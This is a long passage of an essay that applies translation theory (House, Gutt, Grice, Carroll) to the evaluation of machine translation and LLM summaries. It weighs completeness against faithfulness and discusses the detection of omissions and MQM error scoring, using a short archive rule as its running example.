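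When someone gives a text a new purpose, House calls the result a version, not a translation. House's examples include editions for children or language learners, popular accounts of specialist works, and résumés and abstracts. These are overt versions because their new purpose is not hidden. A translator produces a covert version by trying to preserve the original function but applying the cultural filter without good grounds. By this classification, Rendering B, printed in a leaflet of opening hours, is a version rather than a failed translation.

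### What a summary owes its source text

People read a summary to find out what its source text says, so the summary must be faithful to that text in some way. House says that versions are "freed" to become originals themselves, but this cannot be literally true of summaries. Reiß and Vermeer discuss a publisher who commissions a short abstract of a foreign novel to decide whether to publish it. The publisher expects a summary adequate to that decision, not an equivalent of the novel.

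Whether a summary is complete depends on its brief. If a book's last chapter libels a living politician, an abstract that leaves out the libel isn't complete enough for the book's publisher, but it might be for a library catalogue.

Support does not depend on the brief in the same way. Suppose the novelist's agent commissions the abstract to sell the book, and the summarizer invents a happy ending because publishers like them. The abstract may serve the agent's purpose very well, but it misleads the publisher about what the novelist wrote, which is disloyal to both the publisher and the novelist. A brief can justify leaving things out of a summary, but not telling readers that the source contains something it doesn't.

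This also separates Rendering A from Rendering B. A brief for a leaflet of opening hours fully excuses B. A brief that asks for a friendlier tone would justify A's "can" in place of "may", but not its "should".

The distinction is less clean than this suggests, because an omission can also mislead. Suppose a site manager runs out of copies of the archive rule and gives a new contractor the leaflet instead. The wording of B has not changed, but the contractor takes it for the whole rule and infers that copying has no conditions. A summary should therefore also indicate what kind of text it is. Here, a note such as "Opening hours only; separate rules apply to copying" would be enough.

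### Briefs for machine translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have mostly worked without briefs. *Evaluation Briefs*, a 2024 position paper by Liu, Lo and colleagues, describes how organizers of large evaluation campaigns asked people to rank translations "from best to worst" or score them from 0 to 100. The campaigns had general labels such as "News", but the organizers told evaluators little or nothing about who the translations were for. Liu and colleagues argue that evaluators then have to guess what quality means, and that two people using the same system may have conflicting purposes.

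Liu and colleagues propose giving evaluators a brief that states the intended readers, the purpose, the language variety and any style guide. A medical text for doctors and a public health announcement would get different briefs, and evaluators with different backgrounds. The evaluators' brief should normally match the one the translators or system builders used. Liu and colleagues did not test the proposal. They also set aside texts for experts that have to be adapted for the public, saying only that these bring additional challenges. This omission is unfortunate for anyone interested in AI summaries, since many of them make this kind of adaptation.

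In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, Kayano and Sugawara (2025) report an experiment with briefs, which they call specifications. They took statements of corporate philosophy from the annual reports of 33 listed Japanese companies and compared five English translations of each. The first was the company's own, in most cases probably by human translators. The second came from Google Translate. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) produced the third from a plain request to translate, and the fourth from a prompt that named the company, the type of report, the readers (international investors) and the purpose (to make the company appeal to them). For the fifth, ChatGPT received a similar brief and revised the Google translation without seeing the Japanese.

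Two bilingual experts counted errors using the Japanese text and the brief. Eighteen native English speakers, most with degrees in fields such as accounting or finance, ranked the translations by overall appeal using the brief but not the Japanese. The table gives the results for the four machine translations. Lower error scores are better.

| Translation | Error score, first expert | Error score, second expert | Users' average ranking, out of five |
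|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate revised by ChatGPT, with brief | 0.38 | 1.03 | First |
| ChatGPT with brief | 0.70 | 1.29 | Second |
| ChatGPT, plain request | 1.04 | 1.28 | Third |
| Google Translate | 1.82 | 2.29 | Fifth |

The companies' own translations had the worst error scores, and users ranked them fourth. Kayano and Sugawara conclude that briefs help language models produce translations that suit their purpose. The users' rankings support this, although ChatGPT did only slightly better with a brief than without one. The experts' scores are less clear. The first expert found fewer errors when ChatGPT had the brief, but the second gave almost the same score either way.

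The experiment provides much less evidence about faithfulness. The users could not have noticed a mistranslation, and the method they liked best included a revision by a model that had no access to the source text. The experts could check accuracy, but the scoring gave each style error a weight of 1.5 and each accuracy error only 0.7. These weights may be reasonable for corporate publicity, and Kayano and Sugawara say that every project should set its own. Applied to the archive rule, they would count a clumsy phrase more than twice as heavily as the change from "must not" to "should". COMETKiwi, an automatic measure that compares a translation directly with its source text, scored Google Translate (0.830) higher than both translations made with a brief (0.821 and 0.810). The companies' own translations came last (0.783), perhaps partly because some of them added explanations for foreign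 readers.

The comparison also put the human translators at a disadvantage. Kayano and Sugawara wrote the brief themselves, based on industry practice, and the companies' actual instructions are unknown. All Nippon Airways, for instance, kept the Japanese expression "waku waku" in its English report and explained it, while the machine translations used "excitement". The airline may have wanted its English to sound Japanese. Only two of the 24 experts recruited finished the task, so the error scores depend on very few people.

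### Who sets the brief when nobody writes one?

Kayano and Sugawara's plain request read, "Please translate the following Japanese text into English." People who ask a chatbot to summarize a document often give it no more instruction than that. According to Schäffner's account of skopos theory, a translator cannot properly begin until someone has specified the translation's purpose. A language model will produce a summary without a stated purpose. Its training, the developer's standing instructions and the wording of the request all influence what the summary includes. The summary therefore suits some purposes better than others, although nobody chose those purposes and the reader cannot see which they are.

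Readers may decide what they want to know, so a contractor who asks only for the opening hours should get only those. But a contractor who asks for a summary without the ban on copying is still bound by the ban, because only the company can relax its own rule. When people will act on a rendering of an instruction, whoever issued the instruction should have a say in what the rendering must keep.

Context compaction often reverses these roles. The user gives the instructions, such as "ask before deleting", and the developer's compaction prompt is the brief for condensing them. The model itself then reads the summary. The user has the strongest interest in what the summary keeps, but may never see the prompt or the summary.

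A human translator who receives no brief can ask for one, or choose a purpose and say what it is. Nord describes loyalty as a moral principle between human beings, so it is hard to see how a program could owe it to anyone. The duty has to fall on the developers who write the default instructions and on anyone who passes a summary on to others. They could have the model begin each summary with the brief it assumed and what it left out. But the model would generate that statement the same way it generates the summary, so someone would still have to check the statement against the summary.

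## What may a summary leave out?

Every summary drops most of its source text, so it can't be equivalent to it in the way House requires of a translation. The linguist Ernst-August Gutt proposed a looser standard that covers summaries as well as full translations. In *A theoretical account of translation*, he took it from relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed in the 1980s to explain how people understand each other. On their account, words alone seldom determine what a speaker means, so hearers combine the words with what they already know and accept the first interpretation that seems worth the effort.

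### Resemblance by shared implications

Gutt's theory rests on a definition quoted in *The Relevance of Translation Studies* (Malmkjær, 1992): two propositions resemble each other in a context to the extent that they share their implications in that context. Some implications follow from the words alone, as "Nils is a male sibling of Tom" follows from "Nils is Tom's brother". Others also depend on the context, so the same statement can imply different things. In Gutt's example, "There is a police car over there" suggests asking for help if the speaker's car has broken down, and turning off the road quickly if one of its headlights isn't working.

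Gutt also imagines a stranger who stops him in the street and vividly describes having money troubles. A friend asks what it was about, and Gutt answers, "Oh, he wanted some money." The stranger may never have said so, but the answer still resembles his speech because it shares one of its implications, probably the one the friend cares about. A word-for-word report would share nearly all of the implications. Both reports lie on a single scale of resemblance, whereas a theory of equivalence has to exclude the short one.

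Gutt separates direct translation, at one end of this scale, from indirect translation. In a direct translation, the translator claims to convey everything the original states and implies, provided that readers interpret it in the original context. Like a direct quotation, it excludes summarizing and added explanations, so readers have to learn the background for themselves. In an indirect translation, the translator claims only that it adequately resembles the original in the respects that matter to its readers. Indirect translations range from a one-line report to an expanded retelling, and Gutt thinks that dividing them further would be arbitrary.

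He concluded that translators don't need special rules for each type of text, because every such rule is an application of relevance. Malmkjær objects that translators still benefit from guidance on what is relevant for a particular kind of reader and text. An auditor needs that guidance even more, because nobody can check for "adequate resemblance in relevant respects" until someone has written down which respects are relevant.

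### Counting the units of the archive rule

The archive rule is short enough to split into eight units. The table shows which of them each rendering keeps.

| Unit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contractors may enter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. From 9:00 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Until 17:00 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The rule bans copying by default | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Approval lifts the ban | No | No | Yes |
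| 6. The records officer approves | No | No | Yes |
| 7. In writing | No | No | Yes |
| 8. Beforehand | Yes | No | Yes |

Rendering B makes three claims, and the source text supports all three, so its support is 3/3. Completeness is the fraction of the source text's eight units that a rendering keeps, so B's completeness is 3/8, or about 0.38. Rendering A keeps only two units. A generous marker might also credit it with unit 5 because it mentions approval, but A leaves out the ban that the approval lifts.

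Equal weights imply that the closing time matters as much as the ban on copying. A brief can instead give each unit its own weight. Completeness is then the total weight of the units kept divided by the total weight of all units.

| Brief | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 1 for every unit | 2/8 = 0.25 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 1 |
| Door sign with opening hours | 1 for units 1–3, 0 for the rest | 1/3 = 0.33 | 3/3 = 1 | 1 |
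| Instructions for contractors | 1 for units 1–3, 3 for the rest | 4/18 = 0.22 | 3/18 = 0.17 | 1 |

B is perfect as a door sign but the worst of the three as an instruction. Its score also depends on how the auditor splits the text. If the auditor counted the opening and closing times as one unit, B's unweighted score would fall to 2/7, or 0.29, with no change in its wording.

A weighted average can also hide a single serious loss. A rendering that drops only the words "in writing" scores 7/8 with equal weights and 15/18, or 0.83, when weighted as an instruction for contractors. Both scores seem high, but without those words a contractor could take a spoken "yes" as sufficient.

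### Supported sentences that mislead

Suppose the rendering without "in writing" reads, "They must not copy any file unless the records officer has approved the copy." The source text entails this sentence, because a contractor who has no approval has no written approval. A check for whether the source supports the rendering will therefore pass it. But most contractors will conclude from it that any approval from the records officer is enough.

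The philosopher Paul Grice explained this kind of inference in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). His maxim of quantity asks speakers to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Listeners assume that speakers follow it, so they draw conclusions from what is missing. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. Readers conclude, as the teacher intends, that the student is no good at philosophy. A summarizer who drops "in writing" may intend nothing by it, but contractors will still reason that the rule would have mentioned writing if it mattered.

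Whether a support check can catch such a loss depends on small differences in wording. "They may copy a file if the records officer has approved the copy" lacks the same two words, but a careful check will reject it because it permits copying that the source text does not allow. Few contractors would notice the difference between the two sentences.

A summary can also mislead by leaving out a hedge. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found cases in which "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. A support check can flag this change because the new claim is stronger than the original. But an author may put the hedge in a separate sentence, such as "The trial had only twelve patients." A summary that omits this sentence and keeps "The drug reduced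 pain in the trial" contains nothing unsupported, but its readers will trust the drug too much.

Leaving out who said something can do more damage. Gutt recalls a speech in which Philipp Jenninger, then president of the West German parliament, described Nazi thinking without always making clear that he was reporting other people's views. Some listeners thought the views were his, and the uproar contributed to his resignation. A summary of a press release carries a similar risk if it leaves out "the company claims that".

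### When is a report of someone's words accurate?

Philosophers of language have studied the closely related question of what makes a sentence of the form "She said that ..." true. Galileo spoke Italian, yet "Galileo said that the Earth moves" is a true report in English. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *On Saying That*, analyzed it as two sentences, "Galileo said that" and "The Earth moves", in which "that" refers to the reporter's own words. The report is true if, in using those words, the reporter says the same thing as Galileo, which makes the two "samesayers". Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, objects that this analysis cannot handle tense and so misreports the speaker. Tense can matter a good deal in a rule such as the archive rule, where contractors can tell that approval must come before copying only from the words "has approved".

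Samesaying need not mean expressing the same content. In *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning*, Cappelen and Lepore (1997) argue against the assumption that the content of a sentence is whatever a true "said that" report of it would give. People report speech for particular purposes, and the same words can support different reports. If a contractor wonders whether to bring a scanner, a colleague can truthfully tell her, "The company said we can't copy anything without permission." The same report would be inadequate for a contractor who has just received a spoken "yes".

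Two replies defend a narrower link between content and reports. *Semantic theory and indirect speech* (1998) limits the link to what a speaker literally says when using a sentence literally, and *What is meant by 'what is said'?* finds the link plausible if "saying" has roughly Grice's sense. If they are right, a strict kind of report does keep the content of the original, and it would suit a witness statement or a quoted contract term. Summaries are mostly loose reports, and neither reply implies that a loose report is false.

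A fixed list of weighted units therefore measures accuracy for only one brief, and a different brief needs a different list. "He wanted some money" might match no unit on a list drawn from the stranger's actual sentences and still be a good report. The rendering without "in writing" matches seven of the eight units but is a bad report for anyone about to telephone the records officer.

### Measuring completeness with key facts

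Research on summarization applies the same arithmetic to real documents. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces MSumBench, a benchmark built from 150 documents, 25 from each of six fields, including news, medical papers and council meetings. Its units are key facts, short statements that each contain one essential piece of information. For each field, the researchers chose five to seven categories of fact, mostly by studying summaries that people had written. GPT-4o then proposed key facts from each document, and three models voted on which to discard. Finally, three human annotators judged whether each remaining fact could be inferred from a summary.

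In English, three proprietary models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) averaged 87.2% for faithfulness, in the narrow sense that the source supports what the summary says, and 52.5% for completeness. Three open models scored 86.2% for faithfulness but only 42.4% for completeness, so testing only for support would have made the two groups look nearly equal. The models date from 2024, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between the two measures.

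Some of the omissions behind a completeness score of 52.5% may have been reasonable. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their lists don't account for the different purposes of readers in the same field. One reader of medical papers may want treatments and another epidemiological data, and a summary written for the first would lose marks for omitting what only the second needs. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a stricter similarity measure, trained to reward keeping nearly all the facts. On news summaries, its correlation with experts' consistency ratings was 0.02, compared with 0.21 before that training.

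The list of key facts can also be incomplete. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick out every word on a short list that met a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The models were much better at judging words one at a time than at writing out the full set, and their errors were mostly omissions. When models reviewed such sets, they noticed a planted extra item six to seven times as often as a planted omission. Letting the models reason first closed the gap, but only where a compact rule defined the set, and no such rule defines a document's key facts. MSumBench's voting step can delete bad facts but cannot add missing ones, so it probably makes the lists less complete.

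Fox and colleagues' software extracted facts from invented consultations whose writers had already recorded what each one contained. Of the 30 cases, 27 passed a quality check, and in those the software recovered 646 of 650 facts. This offers some reassurance that models can list what a text states quite thoroughly if they have a careful procedure.

They agree much less about which facts matter. Two models that graded the importance of the same medical details agreed hardly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a written rubric, which served as a brief.

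*OmitEHR* (2026) learns from past practice instead of using a written rubric. It uses summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common to predict which sentences of a hospital record they would include, then flags important sentences that a model's summary lacks. Two clinicians reviewed 25 admissions, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. A more elaborate pipeline of language models found 3.3. But past practice is an imperfect guide, because a system trained on clinicians' notes could learn to repeat their omissions. When Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger of the two collections more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts.

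### Can a model notice that something is missing?

An auditor could ask a model whether anything is missing instead of using the list. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested what looks like the easiest form of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave models both the original and the shortened text, and asked for the missing lines. The best of 14 models scored 71.2% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed lines and false reports. Three of the models scored at least 86% in a comparison test that asked them to find inserted lines.

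Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another. A deleted line leaves nothing for attention to act on. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation. The models tested date from early 2025 or before. An ordinary file-comparison program would find every deleted line, but it can't check a summary against its source, because nearly all the wording differs.

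Fox and colleagues studied that harder case with notes that AI systems might draft from medical consultations. They removed, added or altered one fact in each checked note, then tested whether an LLM judge scored the damaged note below the intact one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Eight judge designs succeeded 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions. Telling the judge to check for completeness helped little. The two designs that answered a yes-or-no question about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the intact ones.

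These judges answered without reasoning first, to match the budgets that Fox and colleagues think companies work with. Reasoning raised one judge's score on omissions from 57% to 67%. Changing the task raised it further, to 79%. In the new version, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, rather than answering an open question about what is missing.

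A fuller version of the method also grades each fact by severity. The average share of facts kept is a poor basis for a verdict, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the score. Intact notes kept 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission kept 92.9%. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact worked better. This rule caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, compared with 7.6% for the averaged score at the same rate of false alarms. For the archive rule, the equivalent would be to fail any instruction for contractors that lacks unit 7, whatever its total.

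Even so, the best method that Fox and colleagues tested caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones. The fact-by-fact method also resembles the way they built the test, which may inflate its score. They respond that a physician who didn't know which system was which agreed with it in all ten disputed cases, though the physician was one of the authors. Judges of completeness may also disagree with each other. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that the scores for a medical chatbot's answers depended substantially on which model judged them.

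*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) takes a different approach, changing the source text and leaving the summary alone. It replaces one fact in the source, for example "three quarters" with "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should drop if the summary includes the fact, so if it hardly moves, the summary probably left the fact out. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method ranked a summary with the omission as more suspect than one without it 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best rival method. But harmless rewording of the source also shifts the probabilities, and correcting for this lowered the figure to between 59% and 62%. The auditor also still has to decide which facts to test.

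### Why every list is a sample

Nobody can list all the implications a summary might share with its source, because many depend on what a reader already knows. A contractor with a camera in her phone will ask whether a photograph counts as a copy, and one who works nights will realize he needs a different arrangement. Carl, in *Representation and Resemblance in Translation*, quotes Sperber and Wilson's remark that "anything may resemble anything in at least some respect". Philosophers who count only what a speaker asserts face the same difficulty. Seymour (2010), in *Speech act pluralism minimal content and pragmemes*, says that Cappelen and Lepore readily accept that one sentence, uttered on a particular occasion, can assert a very large number of propositions.

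The eight units are a sample too, and none of them covers the word "any" in the source text's ban on copying "any file". Suppose a rendering keeps everything else but says that contractors must not copy any confidential file without prior written approval from the records officer. The source text entails this, since a ban on copying all files covers the confidential ones, and a marker could tick all eight units. But contractors would infer that they may copy any other file without asking. A full score therefore proves only that the rendering has kept what whoever wrote the list thought to include, although a missing unit does prove that something has been lost.

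## Can human readers tell a faithful text from a fluent one?

In a lecture in Berlin in 1813, the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher said that a translator can either move the reader toward the writer, so that the translation still feels foreign, or move the writer toward the reader, so that a Greek author sounds as though he had written in German. Schleiermacher preferred to move the reader.

In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), Lawrence Venuti complained that British and American publishers and reviewers praise a translation when it reads as if nobody had translated it. Readers then take its wording for the author's own and cannot see how many decisions the translator made. Venuti wanted translators to leave some strangeness in the text to remind readers that they are reading a translation.

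Rendering A of the archive rule supports his complaint, because it reads smoothly even where "must not" has become "should". But awkward wording doesn't make a text accurate, and people can't use an accurate text they can't follow. A contractor who gives up halfway through Rendering C knows no more about the ban on copying than one who has read only Rendering B. Since a rendering needs to be both accurate and readable, it matters whether readers can judge the two separately.

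### Carroll's experiment

Harvard psychologist John B. Carroll had people rate faithfulness and fluency on separate scales in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966). He ran the experiment for ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government on machine translation. He took six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by people and three by computer programs, and drew 144 sentences at random from four passages. Eighteen raters were Harvard science students with high verbal test scores and no Russian, and another eighteen read scientific Russian well. Raters saw the sentences one at a time, in random order, and never saw two translations of the same sentence.

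The raters first scored each translated sentence for intelligibility, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (reads like ordinary text), without seeing the original, and timed themselves with stopwatches. Carroll then measured fidelity indirectly. After getting what meaning they could from the translation, the raters read the original and scored its "informativeness", or how much they learned from it that they hadn't learned from the translation. A score of 1 meant they learned nothing new, and 9 meant the original completely changed or reversed what they had understood, so high informativeness indicates low fidelity. The students, who didn't know Russian, read a careful English translation by two Harvard Slavic scholars instead of the original.

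Rendering B, for example, is perfectly intelligible, but a contractor who then reads the source text discovers a ban on copying, so the source text would get a high informativeness score.

The method is much weaker on additions. Carroll's best possible score, 0, was for translations that had added information to help the reader, so a summary that correctly supplied "2016" when its source gave no year could have earned it. He also removed every sentence that any of the translators had carelessly skipped or left incomplete, so we can learn little about omissions from the experiment.

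On average, the two scales gave almost the same result. Carroll reported to the committee that the students' mean intelligibility ratings were 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for the human translations and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the machine translations. These averages had a nearly perfect negative correlation with the average informativeness ratings. Carroll concluded that, for practical purposes, it would be enough to have intelligent readers rate intelligibility without consulting the original. He still advised collecting informativeness ratings as well, in case a particular translator or program was unusually unfaithful.

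The scales diverged on some individual sentences, which the averages don't show. One Russian sentence meant "by no means every machine may be called an automaton". The table shows four translations of it, without the opening "However", and the students' ratings for each.

| Translation | Intelligibility (9 is best) | Informativeness of the original (low is best) | Seconds to read and rate |
|---|---|---|---|
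| Published human: "each machine is far from being called an automaton" | 8.33 | 5.67 | 4.33 |
| Quick human: "it is not every machine that is referred to as an automatic machine" | 8.67 | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| Machine: "by far not every machine is called automatic machine" | 7.00 | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| Machine: "it far/far not each machine is called by the automatic/slot mach. machine" | 2.67 | 7.33 | 26.67 |

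The published translation wrongly says that no machine comes close to being an automaton. The students read it as quickly as the correct human translation, found it almost as clear, and noticed the error only when they saw the other text. The clumsy "by far not every machine" was much closer to the Russian. The last translation supports the argument against accurate but unreadable text, because the program had printed alternative meanings for doubtful words and left readers to choose among them.

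Only three students rated each of these sentences, so the figures are rough. But the published translation contains an inaccuracy in fluent wording, the kind of error that matters most with language models. Carroll's shortcut worked because the programs of 1966 were usually both clumsy and inaccurate, so clumsy wording warned readers of errors. Language models almost always write fluently, so readers no longer get that warning.

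Fidelity was also harder to rate. When students rated the same sentence, the variance of their scores was 3.1 for informativeness and 1.4 for intelligibility.

### Adequacy and fluency

In the early 1990s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, wanted to compare programs that translated from French, Spanish and Japanese. *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, by White, O'Connell and Carlson, describes a trial in which nine people who didn't know the original languages rated the English results. They scored adequacy, meaning how much of the original content was there, and fluency, meaning how well formed the sentences were. Reiß and Vermeer use "adequacy" in a different sense, to mean fitness for a purpose.

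The researchers divided a human translation into fragments, and the judges scored adequacy by rating how much of each fragment's content appeared in the machine's output. The judges then rated the fluency of each sentence. Scoring adequacy took them 11 minutes per passage, and scoring fluency took four. Professional translators who had judged the quality of the same material by an older method needed 26 minutes.

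This kind of adequacy score measures completeness. A sentence that the program invented matches no fragment of the human translation, so the judges could not lower the adequacy score for it. The adequacy and fluency scores also rose and fell together, as Carroll's had. Out of a maximum of 1, the best system scored 0.86 for adequacy and 0.85 for fluency, and the worst scored 0.25 and 0.21.

WMT, an annual conference that compares machine translation systems, began with separate ratings of adequacy and fluency in 2006. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), it later moved to rankings and then, from 2017, to a single score focused on adequacy, partly because researchers had found that the two ratings were highly correlated. By then the raters were often crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay.

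Freitag and colleagues had professional translators reassess news translations from the 2020 WMT campaign. In the Chinese–English set, crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine, but the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. For the English–German set, linguists had produced a free translation by paraphrasing an existing one as much as they could. WMT's raters had ranked it last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third, behind the two other human translations. Freitag and colleagues infer that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. Untrained readers may therefore reject a faithful text for being free, as well as accept an unfaithful one for being fluent.

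### Fluency against faithfulness in 106 novels

If Schleiermacher was right that a translator has to choose, translations that read more like original writing should generally be less faithful. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) looked for this pattern in 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. The English translations came from human translators, Google Translate and TranslateGemma, a small open translation model from Google.

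To score fluency, they trained a program to distinguish translated paragraphs from paragraphs of 115 novels originally written in English. They replaced every word with a grammatical label such as "plural noun" or "past-tense verb", so that the program could use only sentence structure. It classified 76% of paragraphs correctly. A paragraph's fluency score is 1 minus the program's estimated probability that the paragraph is a translation. They measured faithfulness with COMETKiwi scores.

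Longer paragraphs scored lower on both fluency and faithfulness, which hid part of the relationship between the two. After Griebel and Underwood corrected for length, the correlation was −0.083. A correlation of −1 would mean that the most fluent paragraphs were always the least faithful, and 0 would mean no relationship. A paragraph's rank for fluency therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation in its rank for faithfulness. The correlation was −0.078 for the human translations, −0.051 for Google Translate and +0.013 for TranslateGemma. These scores show little sign of the trade-off that Schleiermacher's choice implies, and none for TranslateGemma.

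Even this small effect may come partly from the measures. Griebel and Underwood point out that COMETKiwi may favor translations that stay close to the structure of the source text. If it does, a translator who recasts a sentence in natural English will lose points even when the meaning is intact. Their fluency score ignores word choice. They also trained it on novels published between 1800 and 1930, so it may rate modern prose as less fluent. No human reader judged any of the paragraphs, so the study can't show whether readers would notice a loss of meaning.

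Freitag and colleagues provide some evidence of a trade-off without relying on automatic scores. Their professionals marked individual errors, and human translators did better than the machines on nearly every type. The main exception was additions, for which human translators received roughly three to four times as many penalty points as the machines. In the Chinese–English set, the human translators also received more penalty points for omissions. Freitag and colleagues suggest that translators sometimes add or drop content to make a text read well.

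### Marking errors one by one

The professionals in that study used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark each error in a translation and label its category and severity. The categories include terminology, style and accuracy, which covers additions, omissions and mistranslations. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard severity levels. Neutral remarks carry no penalty. A minor error, which has limited effect on how usable the text is, carries 1 penalty point. A major error, which seriously affects the text's use or significantly changes its meaning, carries 5. A critical error, which makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm, carries 25.

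The penalty total P is the sum, over all errors, of the severity points multiplied by a weight for the category. Users can give accuracy a higher weight than style for a legal text, for example. With N words in the source text, the basic score is

score = 100 × (1 − P/N).

The archive rule has 25 words. The table scores Rendering A with every category weighted at 1.

| Change in Rendering A | Category | Severity | Points |
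|---|---|---|---|
| "Between 9:00 and 17:00" became "during office hours" | Mistranslation | Minor | 1 |
| "Must not ... unless" became "should" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| The records officer is missing | Omission | Major | 5 |
| "In writing" is missing | Omission | Major | 5 |

The total is 16 points, so Rendering A scores 100 × (1 − 16/25) = 36. An annotator who thinks that "should" stops the text from working as a rule will call that change critical, which raises the total to 36 points and lowers the score to −44. One who thinks that contractors will treat "should" as an order may call the change minor, which gives a score of 52. All three annotators found the same four changes, and their scores differ only because they rated the severity of one change differently.

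The score also depends on how an annotator marks errors. Rendering B omits the whole ban on copying. If the annotator marks this as one major omission, B scores 80, far better than A, but if the annotator marks it as critical, B scores 0.

The formula is also harsh on such a short text. If an annotator marks two minor style errors in Rendering C, it scores 92, but Lommel and colleagues mention 99.5 as a pass mark that a buyer of legal translation might set. They also warn that evaluators cannot reliably judge a long translation from a sample of less than about a page. That warning does not apply to the archive rule, which is a complete text, but a single disputed error can still change the result.

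Institutions choose different penalties. The European Parliament Directorate-General for Translation's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) sets them at 50, 150 and 1,500, so a critical error carries ten times the penalty of a major one, compared with five times in the MQM default. The formula divides by the number of characters, counting any text shorter than 1,500 characters as 1,500. With equal category weights, the four errors in the table would give Rendering A a mark of 67 instead of 36.

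Freitag and colleagues also used 5 points for a major error. They tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. This is a sensible way to compare translation programs, but it doesn't show that a major error is five times as bad for a reader as a minor one. They dropped the critical level because they expected annotators to disagree about where it begins.

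### How much do annotators agree?

Annotators agree more when they mark errors than when they give an overall score, but their agreement is still modest. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, and describes both as significantly better than the agreement from simpler rating methods. In a Korean study, *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024), annotators' scores correlated at 0.57 for fluency, 0.54 for accuracy and only 0.34 for style. Some annotators are also stricter than others. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese–English data, the strictest professional gave nearly 80% more penalty points than the most lenient, although they had similar workloads.

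Lommel and colleagues consider low agreement on small samples inevitable. In their view, readers bring different backgrounds to an ambiguous text, so even well-qualified linguists will disagree about what is wrong with a sentence and how serious the error is. They expect trained annotators to converge on larger samples, where individual disagreements matter less.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) found a more ordinary cause, which is that professional translators often disagree about errors. On a scale where 1 means that two translators marked the same stretches of text as errors and gave them the same severities, pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.35. The paper also used each translator's marks to calculate a score for each translation. Two translators' scores put a pair of translations in the same order, or both rated them equal, 53% to 58% of the time.

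Riley and colleagues then gave the annotators completed sets of marks to revise. Annotators who reviewed their own earlier work found 30% to 41% more errors. After this second look, agreement on the marked text rose to between 0.36 and 0.39, and the rankings based on the scores matched 57% to 66% of the time. Some of the disagreement that looks like a difference of interpretation therefore comes from annotators overlooking errors. But the professionals still disagreed a lot after two careful passes, so Lommel and colleagues are probably right that much of the remaining disagreement is about interpretation.

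Checking one named claim is evidently far easier than finding every error in a text, and annotators agree on it much more. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), five people examined 100 model outputs. For each output, they had the source document, one claim from it and a detailed rubric, and they chose among eight descriptions of what the model had done with the claim. They had not seen an LLM judge's labels, but their majority verdict matched those labels on 99 items, and on all 100 when the labels were reduced to faithful and unfaithful. Individual annotators may have differed more than this suggests, because the comparison uses their majority verdict.

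### Labels for whole summaries

Researchers usually test automatic faithfulness measures against human labels, and many datasets have only one label per summary. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if its source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that annotators are more forgiving and call a summary faithful when most of it is.

Researchers had five language models judge each sentence in summaries from four collections, then combined the sentence scores in two ways. Taking the minimum follows the strict definition, under which a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so a summary with one unsupported sentence out of three scores 0. Taking the mean gives the same summary 0.67. If annotators applied the strict definition, their labels should follow the minimum more closely. But in two collections the labels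 correlated better with the mean for all five models, and in the other two they did so for three of the five.

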